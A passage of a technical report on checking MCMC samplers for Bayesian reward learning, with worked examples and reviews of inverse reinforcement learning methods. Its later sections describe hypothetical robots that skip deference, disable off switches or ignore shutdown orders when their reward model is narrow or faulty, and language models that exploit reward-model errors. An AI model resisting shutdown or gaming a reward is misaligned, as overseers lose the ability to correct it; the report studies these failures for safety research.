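For a particular person's answers, the simplest check is to run the sampler for much longer and compare the results, as Margossian and colleagues did. With 2,048 short chains and a reference run with an effective sample size of 20,000, the combined random error of the two runs is 0.023 posterior standard deviations, so only a bias of about 0.05 or more would be detectable. Repeating the short run ten times with new starting points and random numbers lowers the smallest detectable bias to about 0.02.

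For comparison data, such a reference run takes very little time. The 2.4-second GPU run that Sountsov and colleagues timed gave an effective sample size of about 24,000 for the overall scale of the coefficients. A designer could do one run for each of several dozen simulated people, including some with contradictory or one-sided answers, and choose a warmup long enough for the hardest case. With demonstrations, a long reference run may be practical only in small worlds because of the planning involved.

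Because a long run can also get stuck in one basin, the reference should consist of several long chains from widely spread starting points.

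## How have reward posteriors been sampled in practice, and were the chains checked?

The researchers in the table below either sampled a reward posterior with one fairly long chain or didn't say how many chains they ran. The table includes two methods from earlier sections. Brown and colleagues used Bayesian REX to learn rewards for Atari games from ranked recordings, and Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk to sample action values instead of rewards. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) tested a forerunner of Bayesian REX on the same games.

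| Study | Chains | Warmup | After warmup | Convergence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Niekum, Atari | 1 | none given | 100,000 steps | plots of three weights |
| Brown and colleagues, Atari | 1 | 5,000 steps | 195,000 steps, every 20th kept | rapid mixing listed as an assumption |
| Bajgar and colleagues, nine-square grid | not given | 100 | 1,000 draws | R-hat at most 1.01, comparison with a second sampler |
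| Bajgar and colleagues, control tasks | not given | 2,000 to 4,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 draws | none reported |
| Bajgar and colleagues, active learning, 2024 | not given | 100 per query | 200 draws, 50 kept | none reported |
| *PAC Apprenticeship Learning*, 2025 | not given | 100 per query | 200 to 1,000 draws, half kept | none reported |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath, mixed demonstrators | 1 | 100 sweeps | 400 sweeps | plot of the number of groups, comparison with the true groups |

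None of these studies reports running hundreds of chains. Myers and colleagues came closer, with 100 chains of 20 iterations each, but their posterior had two mirror-image halves, so starting equal numbers of chains in each half already gives the correct split.

### A long chain that moves slowly

For each game, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 recordings of mediocre play by score, which gave Bayesian REX 66 pairwise comparisons. The reward is a weighted sum of 64 features, so they could add up each feature over each recording in advance. Each step of the chain then needed only 12 weighted sums. They generated 100,000 draws in about five minutes on a laptop. If they had used demonstrations instead of comparisons, a single draw would have taken more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

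The chain starts at a random vector of length one. At each step, the algorithm adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight, rescales the vector to length one, and accepts or rejects the result. With 64 weights, a typical weight is about 0.125, so one step changes it by about 4%.

How many independent draws does such a chain provide? Suppose the data say nothing at all, so that the posterior is flat on the sphere and the chain accepts every proposal. The noise can then turn the vector in 63 directions, and the correlation between a weight's successive values is about

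ρ = 1 − 63 × 0.005² / 2 = 0.9992.

At that rate, the chain needs about 1,270 steps for the correlation with its starting point to fall to 37%. The effective sample size for the average of a weight is

195,000 × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) ≈ 77.

This estimate and the others for the Atari chains are the author's own. Keeping every 20th draw leaves 9,750 draws, but consecutive kept draws still have a correlation of 0.98, so they still carry about as much information as 77 independent draws.

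The real posterior isn't flat, so the figure of 77 independent draws is a rough guide to the poorly constrained directions and could be too high or too low. A chain needs fewer steps to cross a direction that the comparisons constrain tightly, but tight constraints also make it reject more proposals, which slows it in every other direction. Brown and colleagues used steps ten times as large for one game, Seaquest, which would give about 7,000 independent draws if the chain accepted every proposal.

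The warmup looks adequate by the same estimate, since only 2% of the starting position's influence remains after 5,000 steps. The chain's weakness is probably that it produces too few independent draws, which is the one problem that extra chains fix.

### What the risk table can bear

Brown and colleagues wanted the draws to compute risk bounds, and their main example was the game Beam Rider. Policies A to D come from successive stages of training, and the idle policy never presses a button.

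| Policy | Mean return under the posterior | 5th percentile | Actual game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

The posterior ranks the four players correctly by either measure. Brown and colleagues suggest that a low bound, like the idle policy's, could reveal that a policy exploits flaws in a learned reward.

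Having so few independent draws undermines the idle policy's mean return more than its 5th percentile. If the return is roughly normal across the posterior, its standard deviation is about 1,000, so with 77 independent draws the mean has a standard error of about 115. That is larger than the mean itself, so the idle policy's first place could be an accident of sampling. Whether the return falls in the tail is less correlated from draw to draw than the weights are, which gives the 5th percentile an effective sample size of about 170 and a standard error of about 160. A bound of −1,557 is alarming even if it is off by several hundred.

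Sampling error could matter more in the game Breakout. The idle policy scores nothing, but its 5th percentile was 1.0, slightly above the 0.5 of the weakest player, so someone relying on the bound would have had no warning about it. By the same reasoning as before, the standard error of that 1.0 is about 4, which is too large to tell from these draws which of the two is riskier. A good policy, which scored 401 points, had a bound of −370.2. The best recording in the data had scored only 32, and as Brown and colleagues point out, the rankings didn't rule out that hitting the upper rows of bricks was bad.

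They then added one recording from each of these two policies to the ranking and ran the chain again. The good policy's bound rose to 289.1, an increase that no amount of sampling from the old posterior could have produced, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

Many short chains would suit Bayesian REX well. Suppose 2,048 chains started at random points on the sphere and each ran the same 5,000 warmup steps. If that warmup is long enough, the chains would give 2,048 independent draws, and the standard error of the idle policy's mean would fall from 115 to about 22. The run would take about 10 million steps of 768 multiplications each, or about 8 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. Grouping the chains by starting point would also allow a check with nested R-hat. Brown and colleagues write that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences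 are accurate and the MCMC mixes rapidly.

### Three weights out of 65

Brown and Niekum checked their chain for Breakout by plotting three randomly chosen weights out of 65 over 100,000 steps, and wrote that the plots "appear to be rapidly mixing".

Plotting three randomly chosen weights could easily miss a problem. If a fifth of the weights had mixed badly, all three plots would still have looked fine about half the time. Even if every weight mixed well, a policy's return might not, because it is a weighted sum of all 65 weights, and some combinations may move much more slowly than any single weight. Plotting the returns of policies A to D and the idle policy would have been more useful. All the plots also came from one chain, so they couldn't have revealed a region that the chain never visited, such as a second mode, which unit-length weights can create.

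The plots are also weak evidence about the later version of Bayesian REX. Both versions used a step size of 0.005, but Brown and Niekum rescaled the weights so that their absolute values summed to one, while the 2020 version made their squares sum to one. With 65 weights, the earlier vector was about a sixth as long, so a step of the same size rotated it about six times as far. By the flat-posterior estimate, 100,000 steps of the earlier chain were equivalent to more than a thousand independent draws, compared with 77 for nearly twice as many steps of the later one.

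In 2019, the idle policy in Breakout had a mean return of 6,256 but a 5th percentile of −135, so the bound did flag it. The 2019 and 2020 versions used different features as well as different scaling, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the sampler.

### Working backwards from action values

ValueWalk avoids the planning problem that Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, has to solve for every proposed reward function. It proposes the action values Q and calculates the reward from them:

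R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b),

where the sum runs over the situations s′ that can follow. If an action is worth 5 and leads to a situation whose best action is worth 4, and γ is 0.9, then its own reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. Because this takes one line of arithmetic and has a simple gradient, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo becomes practical.

Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds of computing per effective draw on grids of three sizes.

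| Sampler | 9 squares | 36 squares | 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, an effective sample size of 2,048 would take ValueWalk about 26 minutes and PolicyWalk nearly six days.

On the nine-square grid, Bajgar and colleagues used 50 demonstrated steps and gave each reward a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. They don't say how many chains they used to compute R-hat. If they compared the two halves of a single chain, the R-hat values rule out a steady drift but not a missed mode. The comparison with PolicyWalk is therefore the stronger check. They ran PolicyWalk for a million draws and found no significant difference between the two samplers' distributions for any of the nine rewards.

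In a later experiment on larger grids, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) generated 100 random worlds of 64 squares, simulated five short demonstrations in each, and took 5,000 ValueWalk draws per world. The 90% intervals contained the true reward in 88.8% of squares, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The shortfall is three standard errors but very small in practice, since draws with 97% of the correct spread would produce it. The experiment resembles the checks on simulated people in the previous section, and as with those checks, good average coverage doesn't rule out a warmup that is too short if the chains start from the prior.

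Bajgar and colleagues also ran ValueWalk on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Here the chain samples the weights of a small neural network that outputs action values. The lander's network has two layers of 24 units, or roughly 900 weights. The first two tasks used 2,000 warmup steps. For the lander, the paper's main text gives 4,000 and its appendix gives 2,000. The runs took 2 to 19 hours.

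They report no R-hat for these tasks. R-hat means little for a neural network's individual weights, but they could have computed it for the rewards in a few chosen situations. They do report how well the draws predict the expert's actions in 100 held-out demonstrations. With more training demonstrations, the predictions became both more accurate and more certain, as they should. Predictions from a sampler that hasn't converged can also improve with more data, so this is weak evidence that the warmup was long enough.

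If each chain needs 4,000 warmup steps, 2,048 chains with one draw each would take nearly 600 times as much computation as one chain with the same warmup and 10,000 draws.

### A hundred steps after every question

Active learning multiplies the number of runs. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses where the next demonstration should start, receives it, and samples the posterior again from scratch. It repeats this 150 times in each of 16 random worlds, which makes 2,400 MCMC runs for every method on every type of world. That is too many to inspect by eye, so an automatic diagnostic would be especially useful. Neither this paper nor Bajgar and colleagues' workshop version reports R-hat, effective sample size or the number of chains for any of these runs.

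The chains use the same 100 warmup steps for very different posteriors. One type of world has three unknown rewards, while another has 100. After the first query, the posterior for most of the 100 rewards is almost the same as the prior, but after the 150th it is much narrower. A warmup that is long enough in one round may therefore be too short in another.

Errors in the tail matter here because the goal is a reliable policy, defined as one that loses less than ε compared with the best policy, with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. The paper bounds the number of demonstrations needed, but the proof uses probabilities under the exact posterior. If the draws were too narrow, the learner would declare its policy reliable and stop asking too soon. In the world with 100 rewards, estimates from the draws showed the best method meeting the standard with ε = δ = 0.1 by the 50th query.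 Its true loss had also reached zero by then, so the declaration was right in this case.

The number of draws also limits the estimated value of a question. Bajgar and colleagues use 20 draws of the reward to estimate how much information a demonstration would carry. For each draw, they simulate a demonstration and compare its probability under that reward with its average probability under all 20. The average includes the reward that produced the demonstration, so it is at least a twentieth of the demonstration's probability under that reward. The estimate therefore can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. With 2,048 draws the limit would be 11 bits, but the difference matters only for very informative demonstrations.

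With enough processor threads, many short chains could be run for a single world in roughly the time the original run took. In the world with 100 rewards, 100 warmup steps and 1,000 draws took about five minutes on one thread. At that speed, 2,048 chains with 100 warmup steps and one draw each would take about 16 hours on one thread, or a little over seven minutes if spread perfectly over the 128 threads of the machine used in the study (this report's estimate). This would give 2,048 independent draws if 100 steps are enough. The whole study would take far longer than it originally did, because the original experiments already used those threads, presumably to run many worlds at once.

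### One chain on many processors

Katupilla and Lakshminath also use parallel hardware, but to speed up a single chain. Their sampler, which sorts demonstrations into groups by reward function, divides the work among several processors and merges the results after each sweep. With eight processors, 100 sweeps took 8.6 seconds instead of 41. With 16 they took 10.3 seconds, because the added coordination took more time than the extra processors saved.

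The merging step wrongly splits some groups, as described earlier. This happens at every sweep, so the altered chain settles on a different distribution from the posterior, and a longer run would only estimate that distribution more precisely. Independent chains avoid this error because they don't exchange anything until they finish.

Their other experiments show that agreement between runs can be misleading. They varied the size of the proposed steps and a parameter that controls how readily the sampler opens new groups. After 300 sweeps, five of the combinations gave exactly the same result, three groups with an agreement score of 0.458. There were actually two groups, which a run of 500 sweeps found, but someone comparing the five runs might well have concluded that they had converged. All five used the same random seed, so they had probably started in the same place and stalled in the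 same intermediate state.

Katupilla and Lakshminath judge convergence by plotting the number of groups and by comparing the sampled groups with the true ones, which they know because they simulated the demonstrators. That comparison would not be possible with real people, but the plot alone shows that their warmup was too short.

### Fitting a distribution instead of running a chain

Because MCMC sampling is slow, some researchers use variational inference instead. They choose a family of distributions, often normal ones, and an optimiser adjusts the mean and spread to find the member closest to the posterior. Independent draws from the fitted distribution then take almost no time and need no warmup.

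Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, does this for demonstrations. Its reward distributions are too narrow because it keeps only a single estimate of the action values. In the equation that ValueWalk uses, fixing every action value completely determines the rewards. AVRIL applies the equation as a soft constraint, so some spread remains, but how much depends on a parameter that sets the constraint's strength. Bajgar and colleagues found that the distribution returns to the prior if the constraint is too weak and collapses towards a point if it is too strong.

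On their 100 random worlds, they gave AVRIL the strength that best matched ValueWalk's draws on ten other worlds. Its 90% intervals still contained the true reward in only 52.1% of squares. The intervals were both too narrow and too close to the prior mean. If narrowness were the only problem, they would be 43% as wide as they should be.

Under such a posterior, a robot appears to have little left to learn. When Bajgar and colleagues let each method choose its own questions, AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 of the 30, while ValueWalk kept improving. The active-learning papers had already found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates "unreliable" for choosing questions.

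The 2026 paper's own method, Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL), fits a joint normal distribution to the action values, including the correlations between them, and derives the rewards from it. This derivation requires the maximum of the action values, but the larger of two normal quantities isn't normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. For two independent action values that each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83, and the approximation drops its slight skew.

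QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of squares, which is as good as ValueWalk. But good coverage across many worlds doesn't mean that the distribution is right in each one. To test how much the errors affect decisions, Bajgar and colleagues built policies from each method's draws and scored them under ValueWalk's posterior. When the policies were meant to maximise average return, QVIRL scored 106.4, 5% below ValueWalk's 112.1. When they were meant to maximise average return over the worst tenth of the posterior, QVIRL scored 49.7, 20% below ValueWalk's 62.1. (AVRIL scored 5.4 and 14.0.) QVIRL's posterior is evidently less accurate in its tails than at its centre, which matters for risk bounds because they depend on the tails.

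The training objective may be part of the reason. The standard objective averages the log probability of the demonstrated actions over the fitted distribution. QVIRL averages the probability before taking the log, which penalises the distribution less for including action values that explain the demonstrations badly. This tends to widen the distribution and could hide some of the narrowness that normal approximations often have.

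QVIRL's great advantage is that it scales to large problems. It learned to play the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from screen images and demonstrations, and scored close to a leading method that doesn't learn a posterior.

### Approximations around a single peak

The Laplace approximation is even simpler. It finds the highest point of the posterior and centers a normal distribution there, with its spread set by the curvature at that point. For the coffee robot with two answers, the highest point has both weights at 0.40, and the curvature gives each a standard deviation of 0.75. The exact mean is 0.43 and the exact standard deviation is 0.79, so the approximation is good for this log-concave posterior.

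A Laplace approximation fails when the posterior has a second peak. In the circle example, where the person twice picked the option with more of feature two, the probability that they dislike that feature is 14%. A Laplace approximation at the higher peak puts it at about one in three million. (These figures are the author's own calculations.) Chains that all started at the same peak gave 1%, because at least a few of them crossed to the other peak.

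Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, updates a normal distribution after every answer with an extended Kalman filter, a technique that replaces a curved relationship with a straight line at the current best estimate. With a single weight that has mean m and variance v, and a feature difference of x in favour of the chosen option, the update is

new variance = 1 / (1/v + p(1 − p)x²),

new mean = m + new variance × x(1 − p),

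where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer. Starting from m = 0 and v = 1, one answer with x = 1 gives a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.80. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83. The update needs no iterations and no record of earlier answers, which makes it very fast, but each small error carries over into the next update.

Zhou and Biyik found that PreferenceEKF was more than 40 times faster and better calibrated than MCMC over only the last layer of the reward network. PreferenceEKF models uncertainty along 200 directions of variation in the whole network, so the comparison doesn't show that a normal approximation is more accurate than well-sampled draws from the same posterior. PreferenceEKF can also represent only one mode, so it would be a poor choice for answers from people who disagree.

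### An error that more draws can't remove

Drawing more samples from a fitted distribution, like running more chains with an inadequate warmup, reduces the variance but not the bias. The expected squared error is again (m − μ)² + v/M, with m and v now the mean and variance of the fitted distribution. For the coffee robot, the Laplace approximation misses the posterior mean by about 0.03. With 100 draws, that is less than half a standard error. With a million, it is more than 30 standard errors, so the user would report a wrong answer with a very small standard error.

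A longer warmup reduces a chain's bias, but more optimisation can't make a normal distribution skewed or give it a second peak. That requires a richer family of distributions, and the user usually can't tell from the fitted distribution that one is needed. Chan and van der Schaar could not have made AVRIL's intervals as wide as ValueWalk's by running the optimiser for longer. Only a comparison with MCMC on small grids revealed how narrow the intervals were, and Bajgar and colleagues recommend ValueWalk partly as a reference for judging faster methods.

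Short chains can also correct a fitted distribution by starting from it. Suppose the posterior has one peak, and the fitted distribution has the right mean but only 43% of the right spread. By the formula for the Langevin diffusion, a warmup of T = 1 would bring the spread to 94% of the right value, and T = 2 to 99%. If the mean was also wrong, T = 2 would remove 86% of that error. As before, it is safer to widen the fitted distribution first. If the fit missed a second peak, chains with a short warmup would miss it too.

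## If the chains have converged, can the posterior be trusted?

Converged chains reproduce the posterior that follows from the prior and the assumed model of choice. The error in a learned weight therefore has two parts:

estimate − true weight = (estimate − posterior mean) + (posterior mean − true weight).

Warmup and extra chains reduce only the first part. The second part shrinks as the person answers more questions, if the choice model is right. If the model is wrong, more answers can make the posterior narrower without bringing it closer to the truth.

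### Splashes that the person can't see

Suppose the robot can carry the coffee fast or slowly. Carrying it fast saves time, which is worth 0.5 to the person, but leaves small splashes on the table, which are worth −1. The true value of carrying it fast rather than slowly is therefore w = −0.5. The robot learns about w by showing the person pairs of video clips, but the splashes are too small to see in the clips. The person judges carrying it fast to be worth +0.5, so at τ = 1 they pick it σ(0.5), or 62%, of the time.

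The robot assumes that the person picks the fast clip with probability σ(w). In other words, it treats every mistake as random noise. With a standard normal prior, it reaches the following posteriors. (The figures in this section's worked examples are the author's own calculations.)

| Answers | Fast clip picked | Posterior mean of w | Standard deviation | Probability that w is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
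| 10 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 29% |
| 100 | 62 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 622 | 0.50 | 0.07 | practically 0 |

After 1,000 answers, the true weight lies 15 standard deviations from the posterior mean. The same mistake affects every answer, so it doesn't average out as random mistakes would.

To see where the posterior ends up, let q be the long-run share of fast clips that the person picks. The average log-likelihood per answer approaches

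q log σ(w) + (1 − q) log σ(−w),

which is highest where σ(w) = q. In general, a posterior under a wrong model concentrates on the weights whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones. Here the match is exact, so the robot would also predict the person's choices between new clips perfectly well. R-hat would be fine too. The mistake would come to light only through a different kind of evidence, such as the person's reaction to the table.

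### Can behaviour reveal what someone wants?

These answers fit a person who likes the fast movement and sees everything just as well as one who dislikes it and misses the splashes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if it is one that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

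Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some of the simplest are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that they want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. A few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into either explanation, so neither can be much longer than the shortest one possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity can't separate a sensible reward function from its opposite. The same ambiguity produced the mirror-image peaks in an earlier section.

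A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to include a lot of detail about human error, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but this remains a conjecture. The results also depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language.

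People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann propose building such "normative assumptions" into the machine.

For the coffee robot, this could be a prior probability of 20% that the person can't see splashes in the clips. After many answers, the posterior has 80% of its probability near +0.5 and 20% near −0.5, and further answers don't change the split. The robot can't learn from the clips which explanation is right, but its posterior still includes both. If the person would notice the splashes in the kitchen and veto the fast movement there, asking first is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. That is more than a penalty of 0.01 per interruption, so a robot with that penalty would keep asking.

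This better model is harder to sample. After 1,000 answers, the density between the two peaks is more than a trillion times lower than at either peak, so short chains wouldn't cross from one to the other. With only two explanations, one can sample each separately and combine the draws in the right proportions.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and inferred their rewards using different models of their behavior. Treating a biased person as merely noisy gave much worse results than using the right model, both in random test problems and in a driving task. But a model with the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, often did much better than one that assumed random noise, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong.

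Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one, both about the best-fit reward. The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data.

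The encouraging result requires the log probability of each action to bend downwards everywhere as a function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the divergence is the relative entropy between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, at the true reward. This condition is a close relative of the log-concavity that makes comparison posteriors easy to sample.

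The bound guarantees a small error only if the human model is nearly right. In the splash example, the divergence is 0.12, and c is about 0.1 for weights between −1 and 1, so the bound allows a squared error of 2.3. The actual squared error is 1, which is enough to get the sign wrong.

Hong and colleagues also tested simulated people who overestimated their control over events, undervalued later rewards or were still learning the task. In every case, the reward error grew with the divergence, without sudden jumps. They then recorded ten real people playing a lunar landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank as the assumed model shifted from near-perfect play towards a model trained on these recordings.

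These results suggest that improving the human model is worthwhile. However, each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, and the ten players' recordings were pooled into a single model. Learning a person's biases from their behaviour is also difficult without prior knowledge of those biases, as Shah and others concluded from a 2019 attempt that Hong and colleagues cite.

### One reward for people who disagree

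Fitting one reward function to several people's answers is another kind of misspecification. Suppose 60% of annotators have a weight of +2 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −2. When two options differ by one unit of that feature, the annotators pick the one with more of it 57.6% of the time overall. After 1,000 answers, a single-reward model gives the weight a posterior mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

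That posterior describes neither group, because it implies that everyone mildly likes the feature and gives a negative weight a probability of about one in a million. A robot relying on it to serve a new person would predict no benefit from asking first, although four in ten people strongly dislike the feature. More annotators would make the posterior even narrower. A mixture model like the one from Myers and colleagues can represent both groups, but the designer still has to decide whose preferences the robot should serve.

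### When a narrow posterior removes the reason to ask

The earlier off-switch calculations assumed an overseer who never errs. To allow for mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who lets an action worth U go ahead with probability σ(U/β), so that a larger β means more mistakes. Suppose the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. The gain from proposing the action, compared with the better of acting at once and switching off, is then

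s² × (average slope of the approval probability) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is the value of the information in the person's decision, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

For this kind of person, the gain is positive exactly when s² > 2β|μ|. When μ is positive, this follows from comparing an action worth U with one worth −U. Weighted by the chance that the person vetoes each action, the benefit of vetoing the bad one is exp(U/β) times the loss from vetoing the good one. But the robot considers the good action exp(2μU/s²) times as likely as the bad one. The benefit therefore outweighs the loss for every U if 1/β is greater than 2μ/s².

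In the next table, μ is 0.5 and β is 0.2. The person vetoes 92% of actions worth −0.5 and 8% of actions worth +0.5.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain from proposing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (twice the correct value) | +0.18 | proposes |
| 0.50 (correct) | +0.013 | proposes |
| 0.32 (63% of the correct value) | −0.025 | acts at once |
| 0 (best guess only) | −0.038 | acts at once |

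The third row shows the result when all chains start at the posterior mean and stop at T = 0.25. The robot gets the mean right, but it acts without giving the person a chance to object, even though the action has a 16% chance of being harmful. The average loss in this example is small, at 0.013 per action. The effect on oversight is more serious, because one way for the robot to act at once in this game is to disable the off switch.

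Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior, so making it as uncertain as possible isn't a solution. Excess uncertainty also reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

A correct posterior doesn't guarantee deference either. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain of learning the person's real preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the machine and the person each have private information, the machine's best strategy is sometimes to avoid shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational.

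### Carey's objection

These results assume that the robot's prior and reward model are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch is most needed when they aren't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which a machine serves a person whose reward only the person knows.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the person knows θ. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the other cases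 add. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason.

The faulty robot can be completely uncertain about θ, but its uncertainty gives no protection because every value of θ it considers leads to the same wrong decision. Carey notes that a wrong prior can have the same effect. For instance, if the prior rules out negative weights, no answers can convince the robot that a person dislikes a feature, and even a perfect sampler will never draw a negative weight.

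One response is to give the robot a richer model. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study robots that can decline orders. With a correct model, a robot that sometimes disobeys a fallible person can do better than one that always obeys. But a robot whose model lacks some features the person cares about obeys too seldom, because no weights in its model can explain certain orders. Irrelevant extra features make a robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a complex model. They also suggest a test for missing features. A robot that acts on its best-fit estimate should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if it often wouldn't, its model is probably missing features.

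Carey replies that such checks depend on other parts of the program being right. For example, if the robot's software treats two different actions as one, the robot will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then carry out the wrong action every time.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that a robot can also stop deferring to a person when the game lasts several rounds, the person makes mistakes or asking is penalized. In the paper's examples, though, robots that ignore a shutdown order usually wait for more information instead of carrying out the rejected plan. The discussion under the post suggests having the robot consider several possible models of the person, as in the 80–20 example above, but this helps only if one of those models is roughly accurate.

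Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to avoid. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops a related idea, in which the machine has five separate objectives in strict order of priority, starting with deference and keeping the off switch accessible, and ending with the learned task reward. Deference then no longer depends on the width of the reward posterior, although the designers still have to specify the higher objectives correctly.

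### Do Bayesian reward models prevent reward hacking?

Developers often train language models to produce answers that score highly under a learned reward model. This training tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors, for instance by being long, a problem called reward hacking. A reward posterior could reduce reward hacking if training avoided answers on which the draws disagree, just as a low risk bound flagged the idle Atari policy. The posterior can't help when all the draws share the same error.

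*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that builds rewards from many non-negative factors, most of which are inactive for any one answer. The researchers used variational inference to fit a distribution over both the factors and their weights. They tested the model on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between reward and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

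They then trained language models on the new reward. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from one of these models before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time and the original's 31% of the time, with ties in the rest. On eight benchmarks, its average accuracy rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, but two of the tests supplied nearly all of the gain. A second model's average barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.3%. (These averages come from the individual scores. The paper prints larger gains, but its averages for the original models don't match their scores.)

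The length result is good evidence that this reward model is harder to exploit in one common way. It is weaker evidence that uncertainty helps, because the non-negative, mostly inactive factors alone could reduce the model's reliance on length.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model that reads a few example choices before it judges a new pair. It outputs a distribution over the probability that one answer is better. A penalty for straying from a uniform prior keeps this probability away from 1. If the penalty has weight λ, the best attainable average is

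(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ),

or 0.67 for λ = 1 and 0.92 for λ = 0.1. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can always improve its fit to a training pair by pushing the two rewards further apart, and the penalty stops this. That should limit overconfidence on the training pairs, but it doesn't guarantee sensible rewards for the unusual answers that a language model may discover during training. The penalty also weakens as the number of examples grows.

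The examples may be more useful for handling disagreement. The model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples in its input. A user could supply a few of their own choices instead of accepting an average over all annotators.

Other Bayesian reward models use their uncertainty mainly to reduce the amount of data they need. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies a Laplace approximation to a reward model's last layer to choose which comparisons to request, much as PreferenceEKF uses its normal distribution. The paper doesn't test reward hacking. None of these three methods uses MCMC, so their results don't show how well short chains would do.

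### What a longer warmup would change

A longer warmup would correct the robot in the off-switch table. At T = 0.8, its draws would reach 89% of the correct standard deviation, the point at which proposing the action becomes worthwhile again. A longer warmup would also correct draws that are off-centre or too wide, though chains stuck at one of several peaks may need an impractically long one.

In the splash example, a longer warmup makes the robot's behaviour worse. Suppose the chains start from the prior after 1,000 answers and stop at T = 1. The draws still give a 20% chance that the fast movement is unwelcome, so asking seems to be worth 0.04, and the robot asks. Once the chains converge, that chance is almost zero, and the robot spills coffee without asking. The early draws gave the better decision only by luck. They would make the robot just as doubtful about a person who had seen every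 splash and really preferred speed.

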